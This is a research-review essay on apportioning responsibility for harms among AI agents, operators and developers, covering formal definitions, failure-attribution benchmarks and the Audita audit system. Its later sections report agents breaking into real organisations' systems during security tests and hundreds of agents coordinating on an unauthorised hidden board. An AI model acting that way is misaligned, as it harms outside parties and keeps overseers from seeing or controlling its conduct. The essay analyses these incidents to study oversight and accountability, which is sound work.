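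Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a way to avoid some of this argument. They want the person in charge of an agent to set its rules in advance, including when the agent must hand a decision back, and to revise them after inspecting what it did. In their view, this person must answer for the outcome regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, so pleading ignorance would not help. If the standard were instead based on actual beliefs, an operator's written rules could be used against them, since a rule about live databases shows that the operator foresaw the danger. However, a duty to answer for an outcome does not determine how to divide it between the operator and anyone else.

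### A definition written for AI systems

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers proposes a definition that people could apply to an AI's decisions and that an AI could use in making them. He keeps responsibility separate from blame, which also requires a judgement about whether the outcome was bad. A party is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, its action caused the outcome under his CNESS definition, and it believed that an alternative would have done one of the following:

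- made the outcome less likely; or
- left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the party would be a cause of it.

Beckers arrives at this condition by criticising two others. Braham and van Hees ask whether the party believed it had failed to minimise its chance of *causing* the outcome. Beckers objects with an example in which two assassins each have a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first will turn on his switch. The second turns on his own anyway, which makes the explosion certain, and the first never touches his.

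The wiring makes this a problem for Braham and van Hees. One detonator works only when the first switch is on and the second is off, so leaving the second switch off can cause the explosion. The second assassin has a 60 per cent chance of causing the explosion if he leaves his switch off and a 40 per cent chance if he turns it on. Turning it on minimises his chance of being a cause, so their condition clears him of responsibility. Beckers reasonably concludes that whether he made the explosion more likely matters more than whether he made himself more likely to be a cause of it.

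Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure does depend on the chance of the outcome, but it fails for a firing squad in which every rifle is loaded. Each marksman is certain that the others will shoot, so none believes his shot makes the death more likely, and under the measure nobody is responsible. The second part of Beckers's condition fixes this, because a marksman who holds his fire avoids being a cause of the death even though the prisoner's chances don't change. Under Beckers's definition, ten agents that each send a delete command, each told in its instructions that the other nine will do the same, could all be responsible for the loss.

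Beckers also objects to the definitions of causation that the two rival accounts use. Braham and van Hees connect each party's strategy to the outcome with no steps in between, so they cannot represent one command taking effect before another. Halpern's modified definition can fail to count an obedient agent's action as a cause. Suppose an operator decides to wipe a database, and that decision triggers both the operator's own command and an identical one from an agent, either of which is enough to wipe it. If the model has one variable for the operator's decision and another for the agent's command, only the decision is a cause, because reversing it stops both commands, while the database is still wiped if only the agent is stopped.

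Rosenberg and Glymour, whom Beckers quotes, describe a gang whose leader orders everyone to join him in a murder. They call the verdict that only the leader caused the death "morally intolerable". Under CNESS, the followers are causes too. People may object less to naming only the leader as a cause when the follower is software, but the agent's command reached the database just as the operator's did.

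His degree of responsibility adds two amounts:

increase in the chance of the outcome + α × increase in the chance of causing it.

Both amounts are measured against the alternative that makes the outcome least likely or, if several tie, the one among them that is least likely to be a cause. If the second amount is negative, it counts as 0. The weight α sets how much the second amount matters, and Beckers does not choose a value for it.

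Suppose two engineers each send a delete command on the same night. The first does this on 90% of nights and the second on 10%, and each knows the other's habits.

| | Either command is enough | Both commands are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who usually sends it | 0.9 + α | 0.1 + 0.1α |
| Engineer who rarely sends it | 0.1 + α | 0.9 + 0.9α |

When either command is enough, the engineer who rarely sends one could assume that the data would probably be lost anyway, so the other engineer is more responsible. When both are needed, the engineer who rarely sends one is more responsible, because they could expect their command to be decisive. Beckers points out that Kirfel and Lagnado found both patterns in people's judgments. The table also shows that the degree of responsibility can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage.

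For the operator who saw a 1 per cent risk, the degree of responsibility is 0.01 + 0.01α. An operator who saw no risk is not responsible, because Beckers uses the party's own beliefs. To hold careless operators responsible, a reviewer would have to replace those beliefs with what the operators should have believed, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do.

### What an AI can be said to believe

Beckers requires very little of an AI. He counts any action that results from the correct operation of its program as under its control, and he represents its beliefs as probabilities over causal models. These probabilities are easiest to identify in a classifier that reports something like a 70 per cent chance of pneumonia. A database agent may report no probability that its next command will destroy live data, so a reviewer would have to infer one from the information the agent had, such as the database's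 name in its log.

Even where a system does produce such an estimate, scoring its responsibility by that estimate gives its developer an incentive to make it less informed. An agent that never checked whether a database was live might see almost no risk in deleting it, and so be assigned little responsibility.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin avoid this by using what an AI should know under standards for responsible AI. Those standards need to allow for how an agent learns what its operator wants. Baum and colleagues point out that a human employee picks up an organisation's unwritten expectations through training and conversation, while an agent has no reliable equivalent. So it seems unfair to hold an agent to what any employee would have known, unless someone wrote it down. In practice, a standard for what the agent should have known therefore applies to the people who built and instructed it.

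Ordinary people seem willing to credit an AI with foresight. In Carro and Lagnado's study that included a developer, participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the losses at 57 out of 100 and the human user's at 48.

### Errors that a person would also have made

Qi and colleagues apply their standard to an AI that flags uncertain cases for a person. Under their rule, responsibility depends on whether the AI flagged the case and whether the error was avoidable (people deciding alone would not have made it) or inevitable (they would have).

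| | Avoidable error | Inevitable error |
|---|---|---|
| AI decided alone | AI and the designer of the flagging rule | AI and the designer of the flagging rule |
| AI flagged the case | AI and the designer of the flagging rule | The person |

The bottom-left cell is possible because a person who would have been right alone sees the AI's output before deciding when asked, and could be misled by it. The formal definition covers this case, although Qi and colleagues describe avoidable errors as ones that flagging could have prevented.

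Their first case study used essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds on the effects of computers. Two human graders had scored each essay from 1 to 6, and their scores were normally added. The researchers replaced one grader with GPT-4 and compared the new totals with the reference scores. Agreement was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They subtracted this from 1 to get a degree of blameworthiness of 0.522. Their own definition requires the increase in the chance of error, which this figure doesn't measure. They also treated the reference scores as perfect. And because the figure is based on the combined scores of the human and GPT-4, it doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from GPT-4.

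The second study used 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A simple neural network diagnosed the clear cases and flagged the uncertain ones. A stronger neural network, ResNet-18, stood in for the human doctor. The F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.896 for ResNet-18 alone and 0.831 for the combined system.

The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had flagged only 2 of the inevitable ones. Under the rule, the "human" is responsible for those 2 errors, and the AI and the designer are responsible for the other 156. That assignment is hardest to justify for 83 of the 156, more than half of all the errors, because asking for help would not have changed the result. A real doctor in place of the second network might have produced a different split, because two neural networks may fail on the same images more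 often than a network and a doctor would.

Qi and colleagues again reply that a responsible AI should consider asking for help. In those 83 cases, the AI gave a wrong diagnosis and didn't ask for help. The wrong diagnosis was a but-for cause of the error, assuming the AI could have given the right one, but the failure to ask was not. There is therefore a causal case against the AI, but not against the designer of the flagging rule, who controlled only whether the AI asked.

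Blameworthiness gives their reply some support. Suppose people diagnose 90 per cent of a certain kind of image correctly and the AI diagnoses 70 per cent. If the AI doesn't ask a person, the chance of error rises from 10 to 30 per cent, so not asking has a blameworthiness of 0.2, even for an image that the person would also have got wrong. But if the AI is more accurate than people on such images, not asking lowers the chance of error and has a blameworthiness of 0. Qi and colleagues' rule would still hold the AI and the designer responsible. The rule is also harsher on the person, whom it holds responsible for every inevitable error in a flagged case, even if nobody could have been expected to get it right.

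### How responsible a supervisor feels

An AI can also change what supervisors believe about their own part in an outcome. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people who each watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into difficulty. After each video, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Every group faced the same drone problems, but an AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable, depending on the group. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

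Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with only one selectable action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six, which did not differ significantly from one another. A standard test of ranked ratings gives a statistic, *H*, which we can use to calculate how much of the variation in the ranks is explained by the number of actions.

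| Rating | *H* | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Own causal role | 58.58 | 21% |
| Own knowledge | 18.56 | 7% |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. In their summary, Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI, but their results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. They also report that participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible, and infer that people treated the AI as a moral agent, a status most philosophical accounts reserve for humans. This inference is uncertain because the statement about the AI did not mention morality, so someone could agree with it while meaning only that the AI caused the crash.

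Hindsight may explain the difference in how responsible participants felt better than their actual influence on the final crash or their beliefs before acting. After the crash, participants with several actions could suppose that another would have worked, while those with only one could not. Their actual influence did not differ, since none of the available actions would have saved the drone. Their beliefs before acting do not explain the difference either, because anyone who chose the action they thought safest has a blameworthiness of 0, whether they had six actions or one.

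The experiment used a simulation with no real consequences, and the participants were not trained supervisors, but its accuracy results still matter for anyone designing an approval step. Participants with one selectable action made better decisions than the others, but cutting the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. The AI's restrictions therefore helped only when people could do nothing but accept or reject its choice, and participants in that group rejected it in about 3 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues question whether human oversight should be required in such cases. They also warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices, which could make supervisors feel responsible for outcomes they had no real way to prevent.

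## Applying the measures to records of AI agents

Every calculation so far began with given equations, but a reviewer of a real incident begins with a log of messages, commands and results. To calculate a score from the log, the reviewer has to know that it is accurate, build a causal model from it, and work out what would have happened if one party had acted differently. Nobody can solve an equation to predict what a language-model agent would have done next, so the surest way to find out is a replay, in which the reviewer restarts the run just before the act in question, changes that act and lets the run continue.

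Researchers often skip the replay and have a person or a language model read the finished log and name the step that went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that reading a log cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Their example is ActBench, a collection of tests that expose agents to malicious content. In 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the content reached the agent through a response from an online service. That figure mostly reflects how the designers built the tests, since 84.6 per cent of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify delivered the content that way. It is therefore little evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

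### Restarting a run from the middle

A replay has to restore the files and databases the agent was working on, the history it could see, and the state of the running program, including its source of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how easily a replay can fail to do this by saving snapshots of 24 states in a simulated task where tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. They restarted the task from each snapshot five times with the same random seed.

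The five restarts always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 states matched. A reviewer who compared the restarts only with each other would have trusted a faulty replay. The differences never changed the final result of the task, and nobody has measured whether they would change the behaviour of a real agent.

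The reviewer also has to decide what to change. Suppose an agent deletes a configuration file early in a run and wipes the database later. The reviewer could remove the first mistake from the history the agent sees but leave the file missing. That tests only how reading about the mistake affected the agent, and it leaves the agent with a missing file and no record of why. To measure the mistake's whole effect, the reviewer has to restart the run from before it happened. The difference can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment called ChainSWE in which coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when the code was reset to a correct state each time, but 36.5 per cent when they inherited the results of earlier fixes.

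### Replays of hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own hardware can reproduce a run exactly by fixing the model's version and random seed and processing one request at a time. Many operators use a closed model on the provider's servers, which process many requests together. The grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting small differences in rounding can be enough to change the model's output. A single replay therefore shows only one possible outcome, so the reviewer has to run many replays and compare how often the harm occurs.

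Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, give a rule for doing this. The reviewer replays both the original and the altered version *n* times, and reports a cause only if the observed drop in the frequency of harm exceeds a chosen minimum by at least

2 × √(ln(4/α) / 2*n*),

where α is the accepted chance of a false report. With α at 5 per cent, the margin shrinks slowly.

| Replays of each version | Margin above the chosen minimum |
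|---|---|
| 100 | 30 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 9 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 3 percentage points |

In an earlier example, better training would have cut an agent's rate of deleting live databases from 3 to 1 per cent. Detecting that difference under this rule would take about 22,000 replays of each version, even with the minimum set at zero. The rule is cautious, and a test designed for rare events could require far fewer replays. But however many are run, replays can only estimate the change in risk, not show what would have happened on the night in question. To conclude that the training caused this particular deletion, a reviewer still needs an assumption about how chance events in a run of one version correspond to those in a run of the other.

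### The cost of an exact search

The time needed for an exact search for causes grows exponentially with the number of candidate causes. Du and Chen's program took 0.92 seconds with eight candidates, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each extra candidate. If the time keeps doubling, 30 candidates would take about 47 days and 40 would take more than a century. An agent can easily send 40 commands in a session, so the reviewer has to narrow the list first, and a cause left off the list cannot receive a score.

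Urbaniak and colleagues found that sampling combinations was still practical at sizes where an exact search exceeded a one-hour limit. However, their method needs a causal model already fitted to data, and they acknowledge that many different models can fit the same data equally well. Much of the difficulty in applying the method to an agent's behaviour is therefore still in building the model.

Shapley shares have a similar problem because calculating them exactly requires the harm for every possible group of parties, and twenty parties form more than a million groups. In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) samples the groups instead and reports an average of about 35 milliseconds per episode in four simulated settings. The small variation in the resulting scores shows only that the method is repeatable, though Weinberg treats it as a sign of accuracy. Sampling would also take much longer if each group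 required a new run of a large language model.

### A benchmark with one culprit per failure

Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), poses a simpler problem. It contains the logs of 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. For each failure, a method must name the agent that made the "decisive error" and the step at which it occurred. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

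Under this rule, if the open access, the overreach and the silence in the three-party example were all mistakes by agents, only the open access would count as the culprit, because it came first. The other two would not count, although each is just as much a but-for cause as the open access.

The definition is also unclear about preemption. Zhang and colleagues assume that the actions after a corrected mistake are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". On the night when the agent's delete command landed at 2:59 and the script's at 3:00, correcting the agent's command would therefore also correct the script's, so the agent is responsible for the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the later steps follow from the corrected one. The script then still deletes the data, so the failure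 has no decisive error.

Three experts labelled the logs, spending between 23 and 31 hours each. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels and settled these by discussion. In the original tests, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Results have since improved. Liao and colleagues compare their own method, EMFA, with earlier ones, including CHIEF, which arranges the log as a causal graph. They report the following accuracies for methods that are not given the correct answer to the agents' task.

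| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Only 58 logs come from the hand-built system, so EMFA's lead over CHIEF in finding the faulty step there is two logs. EMFA also uses a language model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without replaying anything.

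Papers on at least two other methods report the highest accuracy. *ReCast* (2026) reports the best first guesses on Who&When and on a second benchmark. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the best accuracy at finding the exact step with two recent models, but its results are not comparable with those in the table because the models are given the correct answer to the task. Newer models do not solve the problem by themselves. On a separate set of failures, *CatchBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step 45 per cent of the time, and that current models still missed it in about half of cases.

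Finding the right agent is easier than finding the right step, partly because a team has only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on the logs from the hand-built system. The model identified the right agent in 59.8 per cent of cases but the right step in only 6.9 per cent, so in most cases where it identified the right agent, it picked the wrong step. A company that used such verdicts to decide which supplier should pay could choose the right supplier without having any evidence for that choice.

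Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and looked for an action after which success was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 runs. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the step where it stopped is labelled as the decisive one. A method that always names the last step, without reading the log, was therefore correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, this method did little better than chance. Several published methods clearly outperformed it on other data, so not every reported score is an artefact.

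One response is to stop naming a single culprit for each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 failures, with expert labels that can reflect several views of what went wrong. Du and Chen replace the label with a graded score for every party.

### Audita

Du and Chen designed Audita for teams of robots and software agents, where the machine's vendor, the algorithm's provider and the factory's operator would each have a reason to blame the others. Audita combines several ideas from the earlier sections.

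Each party, including any human supervisor, signs its messages with a cryptographic key. Each message lists the earlier messages its author acted on and the intended effect. The system seals the messages in batches, so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion. In the database example, the agent's command would list the request it was answering and the records the agent intended to remove.

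After an incident, the program first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. On the night of the two commands, the script removed nothing, so the program discards it. The program then searches for causes among the remaining messages using Halpern's modified definition, and scores them with the matching version of the degree of responsibility. Each party receives the highest score of any cause that includes one of its messages. The program counts a failure to act only if somebody had registered a duty to act. The supervisor on duty therefore has a variable in the model, and the other 99 engineers who could have halted the agent do not. The program replays each cause it finds and reports only those that pass the replay.

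Finally, Audita checks separately whether each party broke a registered duty. A party counts as culpable only if it broke a duty and was a cause of the outcome. An operator who left access open, as company policy allowed, would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the lost data but would not be culpable.

Du and Chen tested this on a team of agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers deliberately introduced faults and measured how far each method's scores were from the correct ones.

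| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without the duty check | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita without them (the version usable in practice) | 0.159 |

The "correct" scores come from Du and Chen's own definition, which adjusts Chockler and Halpern's degrees for breaches of duty. The table therefore shows how closely each method matches that definition, not whether the definition divides responsibility well. Without the duty check, Audita does worse than the Shapley value and no better than changing one step at a time. Its lead over those two methods thus comes entirely from the duty check, which they lack and which matches the adjustment in the "correct" scores. Audita beats the language-model judge even without the duty check. With the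 smallest of the three models tested, the Shapley value had the lower error, 0.041 against 0.111.

The same caution applies to Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench, a set of simulated accidents that Du and Chen based on 42 public records of robot accidents. In cases where two commands were each enough to cause the harm, the Shapley value would give two such commands 1/2 each, as Audita does. Du and Chen explain that it nevertheless had an error of 0.833 in these cases because it also gave shares to parties that had done nothing culpable.

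Du and Chen's other findings depend less on the exact scores. They report that 95 to 98 per cent of failures in the mathematics test had joint causes, in which a solver made the error and an aggregator failed to stop it from reaching the final answer. Their counts for the three sets of problems are 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41, which puts the lowest figure at 91 per cent. Naming one culprit would miss a cause in nearly all of these failures. The proportion partly reflects the design, since Du and Chen made the aggregator responsible for catching errors and it counts as a cause for that reason. But many real deployments also give someone that job, and in 58.7 per cent of the Who&When logs an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error without being the labelled culprit.

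The language-model judges did worst when nobody was at fault. Du and Chen simulated accidents with no culprit and told the judges that they could answer "NONE", but the judges named somebody in every run. An operator who asks a chatbot which party caused an incident should therefore expect it to name one even if none did.

Changing only the registered duties changed who was culpable in 69.8 per cent of cases, even though the causes stayed the same. An operator who writes the register of duties can therefore influence many verdicts before any incident. Du and Chen conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it.

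They also prove that others can make a party that followed every rule a genuine but-for cause, by arranging their own actions so that the outcome depends on that party. In all 600 simulated incidents of this kind, the rule-following party's degree of responsibility rose to 1, even though the log was complete and accurate. Audita never classified that party as culpable, because it had broken no duty. So a degree of 1 cannot show by itself whether a party took control of an outcome or others made the outcome depend on that party.

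Missing records produce a range instead of a single score. If someone erased the script's command from the log of two simultaneous commands, the agent's degree of responsibility would range from 1/2 to 1, because, on the remaining evidence, the agent might have acted alone. Du and Chen also tried Audita on the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay. It named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, while three judges using the same model scored 41.3, 41.8 and 51.1 per cent, so its advantage disappears without replays.

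### The measures applied to Anthropic's security tests

The misconfigured security tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 provide a real case. By the company's own account, its models broke into the systems of three organisations after it and its testing partner, Irregular, had each missed checks. The variables *O*, *A* and *N* can represent one such incident:

- *O* = 1 if the test environment was open to the real internet;
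- *A* = 1 if the model broke into a real organisation's system;
- *N* = 1 if nobody stopped the run in time;
- *H* = 1 if the organisation suffered a breach.

As before, *H* = min(*O*, *A*, *N*), and all of them equal 1. This simplifies the case by treating the model's conduct as one act and combining the two companies' part in the configuration into one variable.

| Measure | Open environment | Model | Nobody stopped it | What the result depends on |
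|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | Cause | Cause | Whether all three were necessary |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | Whether there was a backup cause |
| Shapley, each would have prevented the breach | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | What each could have done instead |
| Shapley, another model would have done the same | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Tests of other models in the same environment |
| Shapley, nobody had a duty to watch | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Who had agreed to monitor the run |
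| Shapley, each company's missed check counted separately | 1/4 for each company | 1/4 | 1/4 | Whether either check would have been enough |

Anthropic developed the model and was one of the companies responsible for the test. If we count the two missed checks separately and group everything by company, Anthropic and Irregular get 1/2 each, whichever of them was supposed to watch the run. The model's part of Anthropic's half is 1/6 if Anthropic was supposed to watch and 1/4 if Irregular was. The model's share would thus depend on which company was assigned to watch, even if the model did the same things.

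A security test also asks a model to break into things, so the model may have been closer to an obedient agent than to one that exceeded its task. If a hypothetical nine out of ten reruns in the same open environment ended in a breach, and the supervisor is treated as part of the background, the model's share is 100 per cent under the fixed-default rule, 55 per cent under the normal-response rule and 10 per cent under the new-contribution rule. Nobody can choose a number between those extremes without the real rate, which cannot be determined from one breach.

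The measures that use beliefs need evidence of what each party believed or should have believed. If each company was certain that the other had isolated the environment, neither is blameworthy by its own beliefs. If each should have seen a 1 per cent chance of a breach that a free check would have removed, each scores 0.01. Under Beckers's definition, the model would score 0 if it took everything for a simulation, but more than 0 if it recognised a real company and carried on. Douer and Meyer use entropy to measure the human share of control over many decisions, which requires a record of many tests, including those that supervisors stopped.

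### Seven hundred agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. If the breach also required an operator who left a way out and a supervisor who did not step in, the agents' combined Shapley share depends on how many of the 700 were needed. If *q* were needed, the share is *q*(*q* + 1)/(701 × 702), which for *q* = 1 is the earlier formula for copies.

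| Agents needed for the breach | Combined share of the 700 agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% |
| 70 | 1% |
| 350 | 25% |
| 700 | 99.7% |

If we treat all 700 agents as one party, they get 1/3 in every row. Each agent's degree of responsibility ranges from 1/700 when one agent was enough to 1 when all were needed. We cannot tell from METR's count which row applies, because the number of participants is the same in every row. To find out, we would need replays with fewer agents. Sampling the Shapley value would not help much in the first row, since the agents receive a share in only about one of every 246,000 orders. A program that tried 10,000 orders would most likely report a share of zero for them.

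The formula also treats the agents as independent. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. If an early message drew in hundreds of other agents, its author contributed far more than one part in 700. An audit system could detect this only if it recorded the board. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination in their simulations off the record, Audita left 0.157 of the responsibility unassigned but did not shift it onto anyone else.

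### An AI's share of the steps

Some reports include estimates of how much of the work an AI did. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of it, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

This percentage measures activity and involves no counterfactual. Suppose a campaign takes 100 steps, 90 by the AI and 10 by people, and five of the human steps are approvals without which the campaign would have stopped. Each approval is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, while many of the AI's steps may have been failed attempts that made no difference. The percentage also depends on how the log divides the work, since recording each AI step as three lines would raise the AI's share from 90 to 96 per cent. In the database example, the agent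 might have contributed only one command out of hundreds, but the data would have survived without that command.

The share of steps the AI performed is still useful for estimating how much labour the attackers saved. To estimate the AI's contribution to the harm, an investigator would also need to know how many of the same organisations the group could have attacked in the same time using only its own staff. If it could have attacked nearly all of them, the AI made little difference to the harm, even though it did most of the work.
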